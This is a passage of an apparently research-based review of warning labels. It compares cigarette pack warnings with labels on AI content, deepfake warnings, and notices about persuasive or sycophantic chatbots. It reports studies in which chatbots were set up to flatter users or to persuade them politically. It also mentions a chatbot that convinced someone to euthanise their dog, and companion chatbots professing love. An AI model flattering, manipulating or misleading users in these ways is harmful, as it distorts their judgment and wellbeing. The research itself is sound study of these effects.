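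Hiding of the packs increased gradually over several weeks. Disgust at the picture should have caused a jump as soon as the packs arrived, so Pierce and colleagues suspect that the cause was a build-up of remarks from other people. At the end of the study, 26 of the 85 people in the picture group who answered an open question mentioned that family, friends or others had reacted badly to the pack. Eleven reported more pressure to quit.

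Hiding a pack might weaken the warning, since the smoker and everyone else see it less. But in a Canadian study cited by the 2016 meta-analysis, smokers who avoided the pictures were as likely as others to think about them and to take steps to quit. Hiding did not lead to less smoking in San Diego, where 78% of the picture group and 76% of the usual-pack group smoked daily twelve months after the trial began. The picture packs had stopped about eight months earlier, so this comparison tests whether three months of pictures had a lasting effect and can't show what permanent pictures would do.

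### Countries that strengthened their warnings

Unlike trials, national policies reach every smoker for years. *The impact of strengthening cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Francis and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 32 studies from 20 countries that compared smokers or the public before and after a country strengthened its warnings, usually by adding pictures.

Knowledge of the health effects of smoking rose in all 11 studies that measured it, from a pooled 49% to 54%. Across seven studies, the share of smokers who had tried to quit rose from 44% to 48%. This four-point rise is close to the six-point rise in Brewer and colleagues' trial, which is mildly reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses.

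The evidence on how many people smoke is weaker. Prevalence fell from 19% to 16% across nine studies, but chance could explain the pooled change. When the researchers left out a Brazilian study whose surveys were about 20 years apart, the other eight showed a fall of two percentage points that was unlikely to be due to chance. Leaving that study out is reasonable because much else changes in 20 years, but the finding depends on doing so.

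Of the 32 studies, 26 had no control country, so smoking might have fallen anyway. Governments also tend to introduce several tobacco controls at once. Smoking prevalence in Uruguay fell by about six percentage points after it introduced picture warnings in 2005, one of the largest falls in the review, but it also raised tobacco taxes and brought in other controls in the same period. Canada had tax rises and smoke-free laws alongside its picture warnings.

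The effect of warnings is easier to isolate in Australia, which introduced picture warnings in 2006 alongside a media campaign and some advertising restrictions but no other major policy. The studies found that quit attempts rose by between one and four points. Calls to the quitline nearly doubled, from 84,422 in 2005 to 164,850 in 2006, after the number became more prominent on packs. The review found that smoking changed more in countries where other major policies accompanied the warnings than in countries that relied mostly on warnings.

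Other analyses disagree about whether warnings reduce smoking. Strong and colleagues cite one that linked Canada's picture warnings to less smoking and another, covering 60 countries, that found no link. The national evidence supports a modest effect on attempts to quit, but it can't reliably separate any effect of warnings on smoking from the effects of taxes and other trends.

### How warnings wear out

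Smokers get used to pack warnings. *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, a systematic review, describes a study in which the impact of warnings declined over time in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. In another study it covers, reactions to picture warnings faded faster than reactions to text warnings, but the pictures remained more effective throughout.

Before Britain introduced plain packs with large new pictures, 9.4% of smokers in the surveys in *The Response of Smokers to Health Warnings on Packs* reported having forgone a cigarette because of the warnings. The figure rose to 11.7% shortly after the change, then fell to 10.9% about two years after it. Norway switched to plain packs but kept its old warnings, and its smokers noticed and thought about the warnings less than before.

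The evidence is mixed on whether changing the pictures stops warnings from wearing out. NAQC (2019), a consortium of North American quitlines, summarises a web experiment by Woelbert and d'Hombres with 12,600 people in ten European countries. They distinguished between smokers getting used to particular pictures, which new pictures can fix, and getting used to picture warnings in general, which they can't. They found some general wear-out among smokers but concluded that new pictures still helped. But the systematic review describes evidence that alternating between two sets of warnings did not slow the decline, and that the size of the warnings may matter more. The two findings may be compatible, because alternating brings back pictures people have already seen.

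Replacing warnings doesn't guarantee a stronger reaction. In Colombia, *Cross-sectional online survey of the impact of new tobacco health warnings* found that after new warnings came in, people felt slightly less strongly about the warnings and thought about them slightly less. Only some people in the second survey had seen the new packs, but the result was the same among those who had.

Knowledge from warnings seems to last longer than the feelings they provoke. *Smokers' recall of Australian graphic cigarette packet warnings*, a study in South Australia, found that people's memory of particular warnings dipped in the year after they appeared, while knowledge of the diseases they described hardly declined over two years. If the feelings drive behaviour, as the 2020 meta-analysis suggests, smokers could remain well informed long after a warning has stopped affecting what they do.

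### Testing the comparison with AI

People who want warnings on AI products sometimes point to cigarettes as proof that warnings work. The comparison depends on five features of tobacco, which AI products share to varying degrees. A companion chatbot is designed to act as a friend or partner in ongoing conversation.

| Feature of cigarettes | AI image | Chatbot answer | Daily companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
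| A known and agreed harm | Only for some images, such as sexual fakes | No, since most answers do no harm | Disputed |
| A repeated purchase | No, people often see an image once | Repeated use, with varying risk | Repeated use, the closest match |
| An act to stop | Believing or sharing it | Relying on it unchecked | Using it less, or stopping |
| A message the seller can't soften | Only where the law fixes a label | Usually not | Usually not |
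| Taxes and bans alongside | Bans on some images | Few | Few |

Tobacco kills nearly six million people a year. Smokers have heard for decades that it is deadly, so a picture on a pack can work as a reminder. National warnings did teach people new facts, such as that smoking causes blindness, but the meta-analyses found no sign that pictures raised people's estimates of their own risk more than text did. It is therefore doubtful that a warning could persuade a contented user of a companion chatbot that the product is bad for them. The warning might also be untrue for that user, since the harm probably varies a lot from person to person.

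Every cigarette adds to the danger, but a notice that a chatbot can make mistakes appears under correct and incorrect answers alike, so users can't tell from it which answers are wrong. A sexual fake of a real woman clearly does harm, but the harm falls on her, whereas pack warnings mostly concern the smoker's own body.

A pack-a-day smoker in Brewer and colleagues' trial could have seen the warning about 600 times in a month. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every day could see a warning about as often, so the trial's results on whether warnings lose their effect with repetition apply most directly there. The warning line under a chatbot answer may lose its effect faster because it also appears when nothing is wrong, like the false alarms that taught people to click through browser warnings. For a warning on an image that someone sees only once, the one-session experiments are more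 relevant than the four-week trial.

Smokers also leave their packs on tables, where other people can see the warnings. Some of the pressure to quit in the two trials came from friends and family, and a warning inside a private chat would rarely start a conversation with them.

Smokers can act on a warning as soon as they see it, by not smoking. Someone who sees a label on a fake image has already looked at it, but can still decide not to share it. For a chatbot answer, the warning could name a simple step. Advice to ask a vet first might have helped the person whose chatbot convinced them to euthanise their dog. It is harder to say what users of a companion chatbot should stop doing, because some use may do no harm. A warning aimed at people who like the product and don't want to give it up would reach an audience much like the smokers in Strong and colleagues' study, who thought more about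 quitting but kept smoking.

Governments, not tobacco companies, choose the words, pictures and size of pack warnings. The industry has fought hard against this, which suggests it expects the warnings to hurt sales. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Health Warnings* (2026) reports that a 2020 American rule requiring 11 new picture warnings on half of each pack was still in litigation in May 2026. Companies can also benefit from warnings, since the older text warnings later helped them in court.

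Most AI companies write their own warnings and can make them vague, pale or easy to miss. Unlike a cigarette pack, a companion chatbot can also undercut its warning through the messages it writes. A notice that the companion is software may sit above messages saying it loves the user. The law could fix the wording and size of the notice, but regulating everything the chatbot writes underneath would be much harder.

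The countries with the largest falls in smoking did much more than print picture warnings, including taxing cigarettes and imposing bans. For sexual fakes, the equivalent is refusing to make the image or removing it. For chatbot answers and companion chatbots, it would mean changing the product, for example by refusing some requests, setting age limits or capping session length. The national studies give no reason to expect warnings to replace such measures.

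Even though smoking is deadly, Brewer and colleagues found that large picture warnings on every pack led only about six more smokers in 100 to try to quit and two more in 100 to go a week without smoking. That could still be worthwhile across millions of people, because warnings cost little to print. But a company that expects a line of text to change how people use a companion chatbot needs its own evidence. A specific warning about a chatbot's advice might do better, because checking an answer with a vet is much easier than giving up nicotine.

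## Labels that say content was made by AI

Unlike a cigarette warning, which names a disease, an "AI-generated" label tells people only where the content came from. The EU and China both require such labels, and the EU wants them to protect people from deception. They will do so only if people believe content less, or are slower to act on it, when they know AI made it.

### Origin and truth

Suppose a town council uses a chatbot to write a notice about new bin collection days, and every date is right. The same week, a resident writes a rumour, without AI, that the tap water is poisoned.

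| | Label about origin ("AI-generated") | Warning about truth ("False") |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate council notice written by a chatbot | Applies | Does not apply |
| False rumour written by a resident | Does not apply | Applies |

A reader who takes "AI-generated" to mean "probably false" will doubt correct dates in labelled content. If she also takes a missing label to mean "probably fine", she will believe an unlabelled rumour.

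Many people take an AI label as evidence that content is less accurate. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which an AI label made people rate news headlines as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether the headlines were true or false. Participants assumed that AI had fabricated the whole story.

Whether AI made something matters more for pictures and recordings than for text. A photograph is evidence of an event because a camera was there. An AI-generated picture isn't evidence that the event happened, even if it did. An argument for a policy doesn't depend on its author in the same way, because readers can judge the reasons for themselves.

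### A fake confession with a warning in front of it

A fabricated confession is a good test of these notices because viewers who know the video is fake have no reason to believe it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three such experiments in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In the first two, American participants read about John Carter, a fictional local official, and watched a one-minute clip in which he seemed to admit, on a hidden camera in a bar, to taking a bribe. The researchers made the clip by swapping one actor's face for another's. Before watching, some participants read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", with an explanation of what a deepfake is. A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession.

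Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with the midpoint labelled "impossible to say". The midpoint is the sensible answer for someone whose only evidence is a fabricated video.

The third experiment used British participants and a different story. Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, appeared to confess to her followers that someone had seen her eating meat. This time the researchers made the deepfake with generative AI trained on a three-minute recording of the actor.

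The table gives the share of each group who judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Experiment | Participants | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, warned | Confession drowned out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, first experiment | 175 | Not tested | 53% | 12% |
| Bribe, second experiment | 275 | 86% | 47% | 10% |
| Vegan influencer | 223 | 88% | 56% | Not tested |

In the second experiment, the warning removed roughly 60% of the deepfake video's effect on guilt ratings. The average rating was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with one and −0.29 in the control group, so the video raised it by about 2.4 points among unwarned viewers and about 0.9 among warned ones. The 60% figure is imprecise because each of the two deepfake groups had only about 35 people.

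Some participants presumably did not believe the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at people who had read a warning and said the video was a deepfake. Of the 52 in the first experiment, 28 still concluded from the video that Carter was guilty. So did 21 of 47 in the second, and 15 of 30 reached the same conclusion about the influencer.

When the researchers asked people in the first experiment why they thought the video was fake, 22 of the 52 cited the warning, while 32 cited something in the video, such as a visual defect. People seem to trust what they see in a video more than a warning, so labels may work less well on deepfakes with no visible defects.

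### Why a known fake still counts

Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Information keeps shaping people's judgment after they learn that it is false. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) gives a common explanation, which is that people build a mental model of an event and a correction removes part of it. The gap is uncomfortable, so they fill it with whatever information they have, even if it is wrong. The warning on the Carter video discredited the confession but offered no other account of whether he had taken the money.

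Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge another possible explanation for their results. Carter is fictional, so his guilt is a fact only within a story, and the deepfake is a fake within that story. Participants may have judged him as they would judge a film character, by what the film shows. The researchers call this a "nested fiction" and say they cannot rule it out, but they note that participants' written explanations dealt directly with the evidence and showed no confusion about the set-up.

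The results for people who believed the warning also have a less troubling explanation. The researchers counted anyone who leaned towards thinking the video was fake as believing the warning, including people who answered only "maybe yes". Someone who is 70% sure that a confession is fake should still allow a 30% chance that it is real, so they could reasonably rate Carter as somewhat more likely to be guilty. Part of the video's remaining influence may therefore come from ordinary doubt about the warning.

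Spearing and colleagues, including Clark and Lewandowsky, ran two larger experiments with 1,250 British participants each. Everyone read a briefing about a hit-and-run crash. Most then watched a deepfake in which a woman claimed to have seen a local politician, Christian Whittaker, at the wheel. Besides disclosing the video's origin, the warning said that "the content is likely to be false", and it stayed on screen by itself for at least five seconds. Warned viewers thought Whittaker less guilty than unwarned viewers did. But in both experiments, they still thought him guiltier than people who had read only the briefing did.

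In the second of these experiments, some participants also heard a voiceover that described the woman as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and the voiceover together removed only about half of the video's effect, so the warning alone removed less than that. Whittaker is also fictional, so the objection about stories still applies despite the larger samples.

*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by a team led by Michael Hameleers. It involved more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands, some of whom watched deepfakes of real politicians. The American video made Nancy Pelosi seem to sympathise with the rioters who stormed the Capitol. Viewers found the deepfakes much less believable than genuine speeches, but they still thought worse of the politicians afterwards,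 and the damage was greatest among the politicians' own supporters. A point-by-point fact-check further lowered belief in the videos but did nothing to repair the politicians' reputations.

But most of the damage had faded by the end of the week. The experiment also measured how people felt about a politician, not what they thought she had done. From these studies, it is fairly safe to conclude that a warning reduces a deepfake's influence without eliminating it. It is much less certain how much influence remains in real life, and for how long.

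### Arguments that persuade with or without a label

AI can also influence people through written arguments that contain no fabricated evidence. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether a label makes such arguments less persuasive. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a message in favour of each of four policies on which few people hold firm views, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The 1,601 American participants each rated their support for one policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message about it. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to be told that an expert AI model had written the message, that a human policy expert had written it, or nothing about the author.

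Support rose by 9.74 points on average after participants read the message. In the journal version, Gallegos and colleagues (2026) report that 92.0% of participants who saw a label believed it. But the label did not significantly affect how much participants' support changed, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

Messages labelled as AI-written moved people 0.11 points more than unlabelled messages, with an interval from −1.73 to 1.96. This rules out the label reducing the effect by more than about 1.7 points, which is less than a fifth of the total. The comparison with the human label is slightly less clear. Messages labelled as AI-written moved people 1.04 points less than those labelled as human-written, with an interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more. The 2025 preprint also reports that older participants moved about three points less when they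 thought that AI, not a human expert, had written the message.

Calling the model an "expert" may have made the AI label more flattering than a plain one. Also, 31% of the people who saw no label thought that AI had written the message.

Other research seems to contradict this. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they thought AI had written them, especially if the alternative was a human expert. But rating an argument as persuasive is different from being persuaded by it, and Gallegos and colleagues note that ratings of political messages do not reliably predict their effect. In another study in the survey, people who learned that advice came from AI thought its source less competent but were just as willing to use the advice.

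*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports the same split between opinions of a text and its effects. The study surveyed 3,861 British adults drawn at random from a list of postal addresses, a better sample than in most experiments in this field, which use people who sign up to answer surveys online. In mid-2024, participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a small "AI" icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated it.

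The label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. It did not change support for the policy (−0.02 points on a five-point scale) or concern about misinformation in general.

The result for support is weaker evidence than that of Gallegos and colleagues, because everyone in the British study read the article, so there was no comparison group to show whether it persuaded anyone. If it didn't, the label had no persuasion to reduce. Half of the participants first read a short introduction to generative AI, and the label lowered perceived accuracy only about a third as much for them as for the rest. The label's effect on perceived accuracy may therefore shrink as people get used to AI.

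These null results do not necessarily mean that the labels failed. Gallegos and colleagues corrected the factual errors in their messages by hand, so readers were considering fairly sound arguments, and a sound argument is no worse because a machine wrote it. The result is more worrying if the argument is misleading. It is also more worrying if somebody uses AI to produce thousands of versions of an argument, because a reader who sees one labelled message can't tell that the others exist.

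### "AI-generated" and "False" on the same picture

Fact-checkers' warnings have a better record. Wittenberg and colleagues summarise research, including work by the psychologists Cameron Martel and David Rand, in which warnings on content that fact-checkers had judged false generally made people believe and share it less, even if they were inclined to dismiss the warnings as biased.

Wittenberg and colleagues also tested both kinds of notice on the same posts. In two experiments in late 2023, 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post containing an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. Some saw the post alone, and others saw it with a small banner under the image. Participants said how likely they were to share or like the post, did an unrelated task and then rated how much they believed its claims.

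Every banner lowered belief. In the first experiment, the "AI-generated" banner lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. The gap between "AI-generated" and "False" could be due to chance. In the second experiment, a banner stating that the image was made by AI and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

The difference was clearer for sharing. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" barely changed people's stated willingness to share the post (−0.04 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.08), while the "False" and "Manipulated" banners both reduced it. In the second experiment, the banners' effects on sharing tended to be smaller and more alike, so it is unclear whether stronger wording works better. Participants also reported what they would do with a single post, whereas people scrolling through a feed could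 easily miss a small banner. Some participants said they missed it even in the experiment.

The difference is most likely because a "False" label directly indicates whether to believe a claim, whereas readers have to infer this from an "AI-generated" label. People also have reasons to share images they know are AI-generated, such as jokes, whereas sharing something marked false can embarrass them. A full fact-check can also explain what really happened, filling the gap that a bare notice leaves in a person's understanding of an event.

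Labels that say content was made by AI are easier to apply at scale than fact-checks. The maker of an image generator can mark every picture when it is created, without knowing how people will use it. A fact-checker has to find out whether a claim is true, and by then many people may have seen it. But because origin labels go on every picture regardless of its use, they can't distinguish a fabricated picture of a riot from a birthday card.

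### What happens to content without a label

No labelling system will catch every fake, and if some posts carry an "AI-generated" label, people might assume that the rest are real. Wittenberg and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it. Fact-checks have a similar side effect, called the implied truth effect, in which warnings on some false headlines make false headlines without warnings seem more accurate.

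Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested the implied authenticity effect on 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each person saw 12 mock Instagram posts, mostly about politics, and judged whether the event in each picture had really happened. Six of the pictures were real news photographs, and six were generated or altered with AI. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI pictures, chosen at random, carried either an "AI-generated" or a "Misleading" label.

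The two labels lowered belief in the pictures that carried them by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations. The similarity is less surprising given that the "Misleading" label also included smaller text identifying the media as AI-generated.

The labels also raised belief in unlabelled pictures by 0.06 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.10), about a fifth of the direct effect. The increase was reliable for genuine photographs, where more belief is a good thing. It was about half as large for unlabelled AI pictures and could have been due to chance, but the study was too small to tell whether the effect differed between the two kinds of picture.

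These figures allow a rough estimate of how many fakes a platform must catch before labelling does more good than harm. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered belief in a fake by about 0.092, and seeing labels elsewhere raised belief in an unlabelled picture by about 0.019. If a platform labels a share c of the fakes, the average change in belief in all fakes is

−0.092c + 0.019(1 − c)

which is zero when c is about 0.17. A platform that labels more than about one fake in six would therefore reduce belief in fakes overall. The same sum for the best-known experiment on fact-checked headlines, with figures that Pawelczyk and colleagues quote, gives about one in four. This assumes that the side effect stays the same size however many labels people see, which nobody has shown. The participants were also young and skilled with the internet, and older people might respond differently.

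Notices can also make people doubt real content. In the second Carter experiment, some participants watched a genuine recording of the actor's confession after being warned that it was a deepfake. The share who judged him guilty because of the video fell from 90% to 66%. A politician caught on camera could exploit this doubt by calling the footage fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. A general reminder that deepfakes exist also lowered guilt ratings for the genuine video, and it did not help people recognise the fake one. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding such general warnings.

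### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets labelling rules for providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. The rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Providers must mark what their systems produce in a form that software can read. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that they had until 2 December 2026 to do so for systems already on the market.

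Deployers are responsible for the labels that ordinary people see. They must label deepfakes and, according to the European Commission, AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it or an editor has taken control of it.

China's rules took effect in September 2025 and go further. Pawelczyk and colleagues summarise them.

| | EU (Article 50) | China |
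|---|---|---|
| Visible labels | Deepfakes, and unreviewed AI text on matters of public interest | All AI-generated text, audio, images and video |
| Hidden marks | Machine-readable marks on AI output | Labels in the file's metadata |
| Penalties | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover | For removing labels, and for labelling human work as AI-made |

According to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026), the EU rules are meant to help people recognise AI and AI-made content, which should reduce the risk of deception and manipulation.

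The evidence for labels is strongest on whether they help people recognize AI-generated content. Nearly everyone Gallegos and colleagues told that an author was an AI believed it, and Wittenberg and colleagues' participants found "AI-generated" more helpful than "False" for understanding how an image was made. Labels can only do this if people see them. In the deepfake experiments the warning appeared alone on the screen, whereas an icon in the corner of a video competes with the video for attention. Kaiser and colleagues found that most students overlooked a line of text beside a search result.

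The case that labels reduce deception is weaker. Labels slightly lower belief in fabricated images, and a prominent warning can remove perhaps half of a deepfake's influence. But someone who fabricates a confession to ruin an opponent is unlikely to label it, so in the worst cases a platform would have to detect the fake and label it.

There is little evidence that labels reduce manipulation, if manipulation means being persuaded by an AI-written argument. The one experiment that measured changes of opinion precisely found almost no effect. The persuasion could still be open and honest, but a law meant to weaken AI propaganda needs something stronger than a label.

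China's wider coverage should leave fewer unlabelled fakes for people to mistake for real pictures. But most of the labels will be on harmless content, so people may get used to ignoring them. Accurate text will also lose some credibility. The penalty for labelling human work as AI-made makes sense given the Carter experiment, because a false label can discredit a genuine recording.

Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that regulators should consider removing or prohibiting deepfakes as well as labelling them. A label would do little for the person shown in a non-consensual intimate image. From December 2026, the EU will ban AI systems that generate such images, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

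The exemption for reviewed text is harder to judge. It makes an editor responsible for what the article claims, which matters more to readers than who drafted it. But a false article would need no label if a careless editor had approved it, and the council's accurate notice might need one if nobody had checked it.

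## Warnings about the chatbot itself

Warning users effectively about a chatbot is harder than labeling a finished picture or article, because the chatbot keeps replying after the user has read the warning and adapts each reply to what the user types. Two large experiments from 2026 tested such warnings, and their results seem to conflict.

### A banner above a flattering chatbot

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) placed warnings above a chatbot while 2,610 online participants discussed real quarrels with it. Every participant had been through something very similar to one of four situations, such as excluding somebody or interfering in another person's business. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with instructions to treat the user's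 actions as reasonable and morally acceptable. Each conversation lasted eight turns.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no notice or one of three banners, which stayed on screen throughout. The simplest banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." Another described the chatbot as AI that "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The strongest added that this behaviour had harmed people's relationships and well-being. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and how far they had been in the right. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better or change something about themselves.

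The plain banner had no detectable effect on any measure. The table gives the effects of the two sycophancy warnings, in standard deviations, compared with no notice.

| Outcome | Sycophancy warning | Sycophancy warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling of being in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
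| Willingness to make amends | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but not its influence on them, and that such warnings may give a false sense of protection. The results for making amends support this fairly well, particularly for the stronger warning, but the results for feeling in the right are less clear. Before the experiment, the team decided to conclude that a warning had no meaningful effect only if the interval excluded a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations. Neither sycophancy warning met that standard for feeling in the right. The estimated effects on this outcome, −0.08 and −0.09, are also nearly as large as the −0.11 for objectivity, which the team counts as a real change.

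The experiment had no group that talked to a balanced chatbot, and participants did not rate their own conduct before the conversation. Earlier experiments found that a flattering chatbot makes people less willing to repair a conflict than a more balanced one does. Without either comparison, we can't tell how much the chatbot influenced participants in this experiment, or how much of that influence the banners could have removed.

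### A notice before a political argument

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned people about a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 Americans each discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5.

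Participants first rated their attitudes on a scale from 0 to 100. If they leaned clearly one way, the chatbot argued for the other side. For people near the middle, the researchers picked the chatbot's side at random. After at least three exchanges, participants answered the same questions again.

Before the conversation, some participants read in a short notice that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate", and may present information selectively. In the second experiment, another group also learned which side their chatbot would argue for.

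Orchinik and Rand pooled both experiments and found that the warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1%, with an interval from 36.8% to 59.5%. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference compared with the general notice alone. Participants could probably work out its side within a reply or two.

After the warning, trust in generative AI as a whole fell by only 0.83 points out of 100, with an interval that included zero. Orchinik and Rand's notice therefore lowered influence without reliably reducing trust in AI, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found that their banners lowered trust in the chatbot but did not reliably reduce its influence. The two teams measured different kinds of trust, but a company that tests a warning by asking users whether they trust its chatbot could overestimate or underestimate how much the warning reduces the chatbot's influence.

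The result has two weaknesses. People who have just read about manipulation may not want to admit that a chatbot moved them, so some may have reported less change than they felt. Only one question asked for more than an opinion, the one about which of two charities should receive $100. Every chatbot in the experiments was also trying to persuade, so nobody knows whether the notice would make people resist good arguments too. Conversations with chatbots have reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and a warning could weaken that benefit. Orchinik and Rand raise this problem themselves and call for research on how to make people more discerning instead of more sceptical of everything.

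### What research on forewarning adds

Orchinik and Rand based their notice on older research about forewarning, or telling people that someone is about to try to influence them. In a 1977 paper they cite, Petty and Cacioppo linked resistance to the thoughts a warning prompts. Someone who expects an argument can start thinking of replies before it arrives. According to a later theory, called persuasion knowledge, people learn to recognise attempts to influence them and resist once they see what the persuader wants.

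This helps explain why a persuasion notice can work when an AI-origin label on a written argument does not. "Written by AI" identifies the source but gives readers no reason to think someone is trying to influence them.

Recognising a tactic doesn't always make people resist it, though. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, cite evidence that thinking about a persuader's tactics can make the persuader more credible if the tactic seems credible. They add that nobody has studied whether users see a chatbot's disclaimers and citations as honest or manipulative. A sycophancy warning could conceivably make a chatbot seem candid, although Ibrahim and colleagues' participants trusted it less after seeing one.

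### Why the two warnings might differ

Timing is the simplest explanation. Orchinik and Rand's participants read their notice before the conversation, when they had nothing else to focus on and could prepare objections. Someone typing about a painful quarrel may never look up at a banner, as most of Kaiser and colleagues' students missed the text beside a search result. But the sycophancy banners lowered trust, so a fair number of participants must have read them. Timing could still matter if people read the banner only after the first few replies had reassured them.

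The studies also differed in whether the chatbot agreed with participants. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot usually argued against what participants already thought, so a warned person could resist by keeping their original opinion. Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbot took the participants' side, so to resist it they had to go against their own first instinct and decide that they might have behaved badly. A warning that encourages people to hold on to their views therefore protects them when a chatbot disagrees with them, but not when it flatters them.

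The wording may have widened this difference. Readers told that a chatbot can be set up to manipulate know to be wary of it, but those told that it agrees with people who are wrong have to suspect that they are wrong themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues point to the third-person effect, in which people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. They also cite research on flattery between people, which found that it still influences behaviour even when its target recognises it as insincere.

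They also suggest that a warning changes what people conclude about a chatbot on reflection, while flattery works by making them feel understood and validated. This fits the finding that neither sycophancy warning reduced that feeling, but the experiment did not test whether the feeling caused the influence.

The gap probably has more to do with the chatbot's agreement with users than with the topic. Most people care more about whether they wronged a friend than about zoning, which could also explain the gap, but Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels failed to stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions.

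### Half the influence, or two points

The gap may also be smaller than the headlines make it look, because one result is a percentage and the other is in standard deviations. In points, Orchinik and Rand's warnings reduced attitude change by 2.06 on the 100-point scale, with an interval from 0.73 to 3.40. Without a warning, attitudes moved by about 8.42 points towards the chatbot's side. Dividing one figure by the other gives a reduction of about a quarter:

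2.06 / 8.42 ≈ 0.24

The published 48% comes from a different calculation. Orchinik and Rand calculated the percentage reduction separately for each warning, topic and style of argument, and averaged the 32 results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. They used percentages because persuasion varied a lot between topics. That is reasonable, but the 8.42 figure is very uncertain (0.50 to 16.34), so "about half" sounds more certain than it is.

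The estimate that the warning cut persuasion by a quarter may be too low, because some of the 8.42 points may not be persuasion. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time, even without any intervention. The chatbot always argued against people with strong views, so this drift would look like persuasion. If drift made up three of the 8.42 points, the warning would have removed 2.06 of the remaining 5.42, or 38%. Comparing warned and unwarned people avoids this problem, so the two-point difference between them is more reliable than the estimate of a quarter.

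Ibrahim and colleagues asked people how far they felt in the right on a scale from 1 to 7. If the standard deviation was 1.5 points, the stronger warning's effect of −0.09 standard deviations equals a reduction of about 0.14 points, or 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. The interval would run from a reduction of 5 points to an increase of half a point. The sycophancy warning might therefore have had as large an effect as the persuasion notice, in an experiment too imprecise to detect it. Orchinik and Rand could detect small effects more easily because they measured each person's attitude twice.

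This argument doesn't apply to making amends, where the estimate for the stronger warning is close to zero. On the same assumption, the estimate's interval excludes an improvement of more than about 2.3 points.

### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers would need to vary the relevant factors within one experiment to separate these explanations. Participants would bring either a political opinion or a real quarrel and rate from 0 to 100 how right they thought they were. The chatbot would then argue against them, flatter them or set out both sides fairly. Some participants would see no warning, some would read one before the conversation and some would see the same words in a banner during it. Everyone would then repeat the rating.

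If timing explains the gap, the notice shown beforehand should work better than the banner whatever the chatbot does. If warnings fail when a chatbot agrees with the user, they should work against the arguing chatbot and fail against the flattering one, on both politics and quarrels. If people can't correct their view of themselves, warnings should do little in the quarrels even when the chatbot is unfairly critical. Comparison with the even-handed chatbot would show how much influence there was for a warning to remove, and whether a warning makes people ignore fair advice.

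That design has 18 groups. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 people per group to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, so 18 groups would need 12,600 people. Comparing the effects of warnings between groups would take more people, although rating everyone twice would reduce the number.

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Some notices remind users that the chatbot is a machine. New York, for instance, requires companion chatbots to give this reminder at least every three hours. The idea is that people who keep this in mind will be less likely to depend on the chatbot emotionally.

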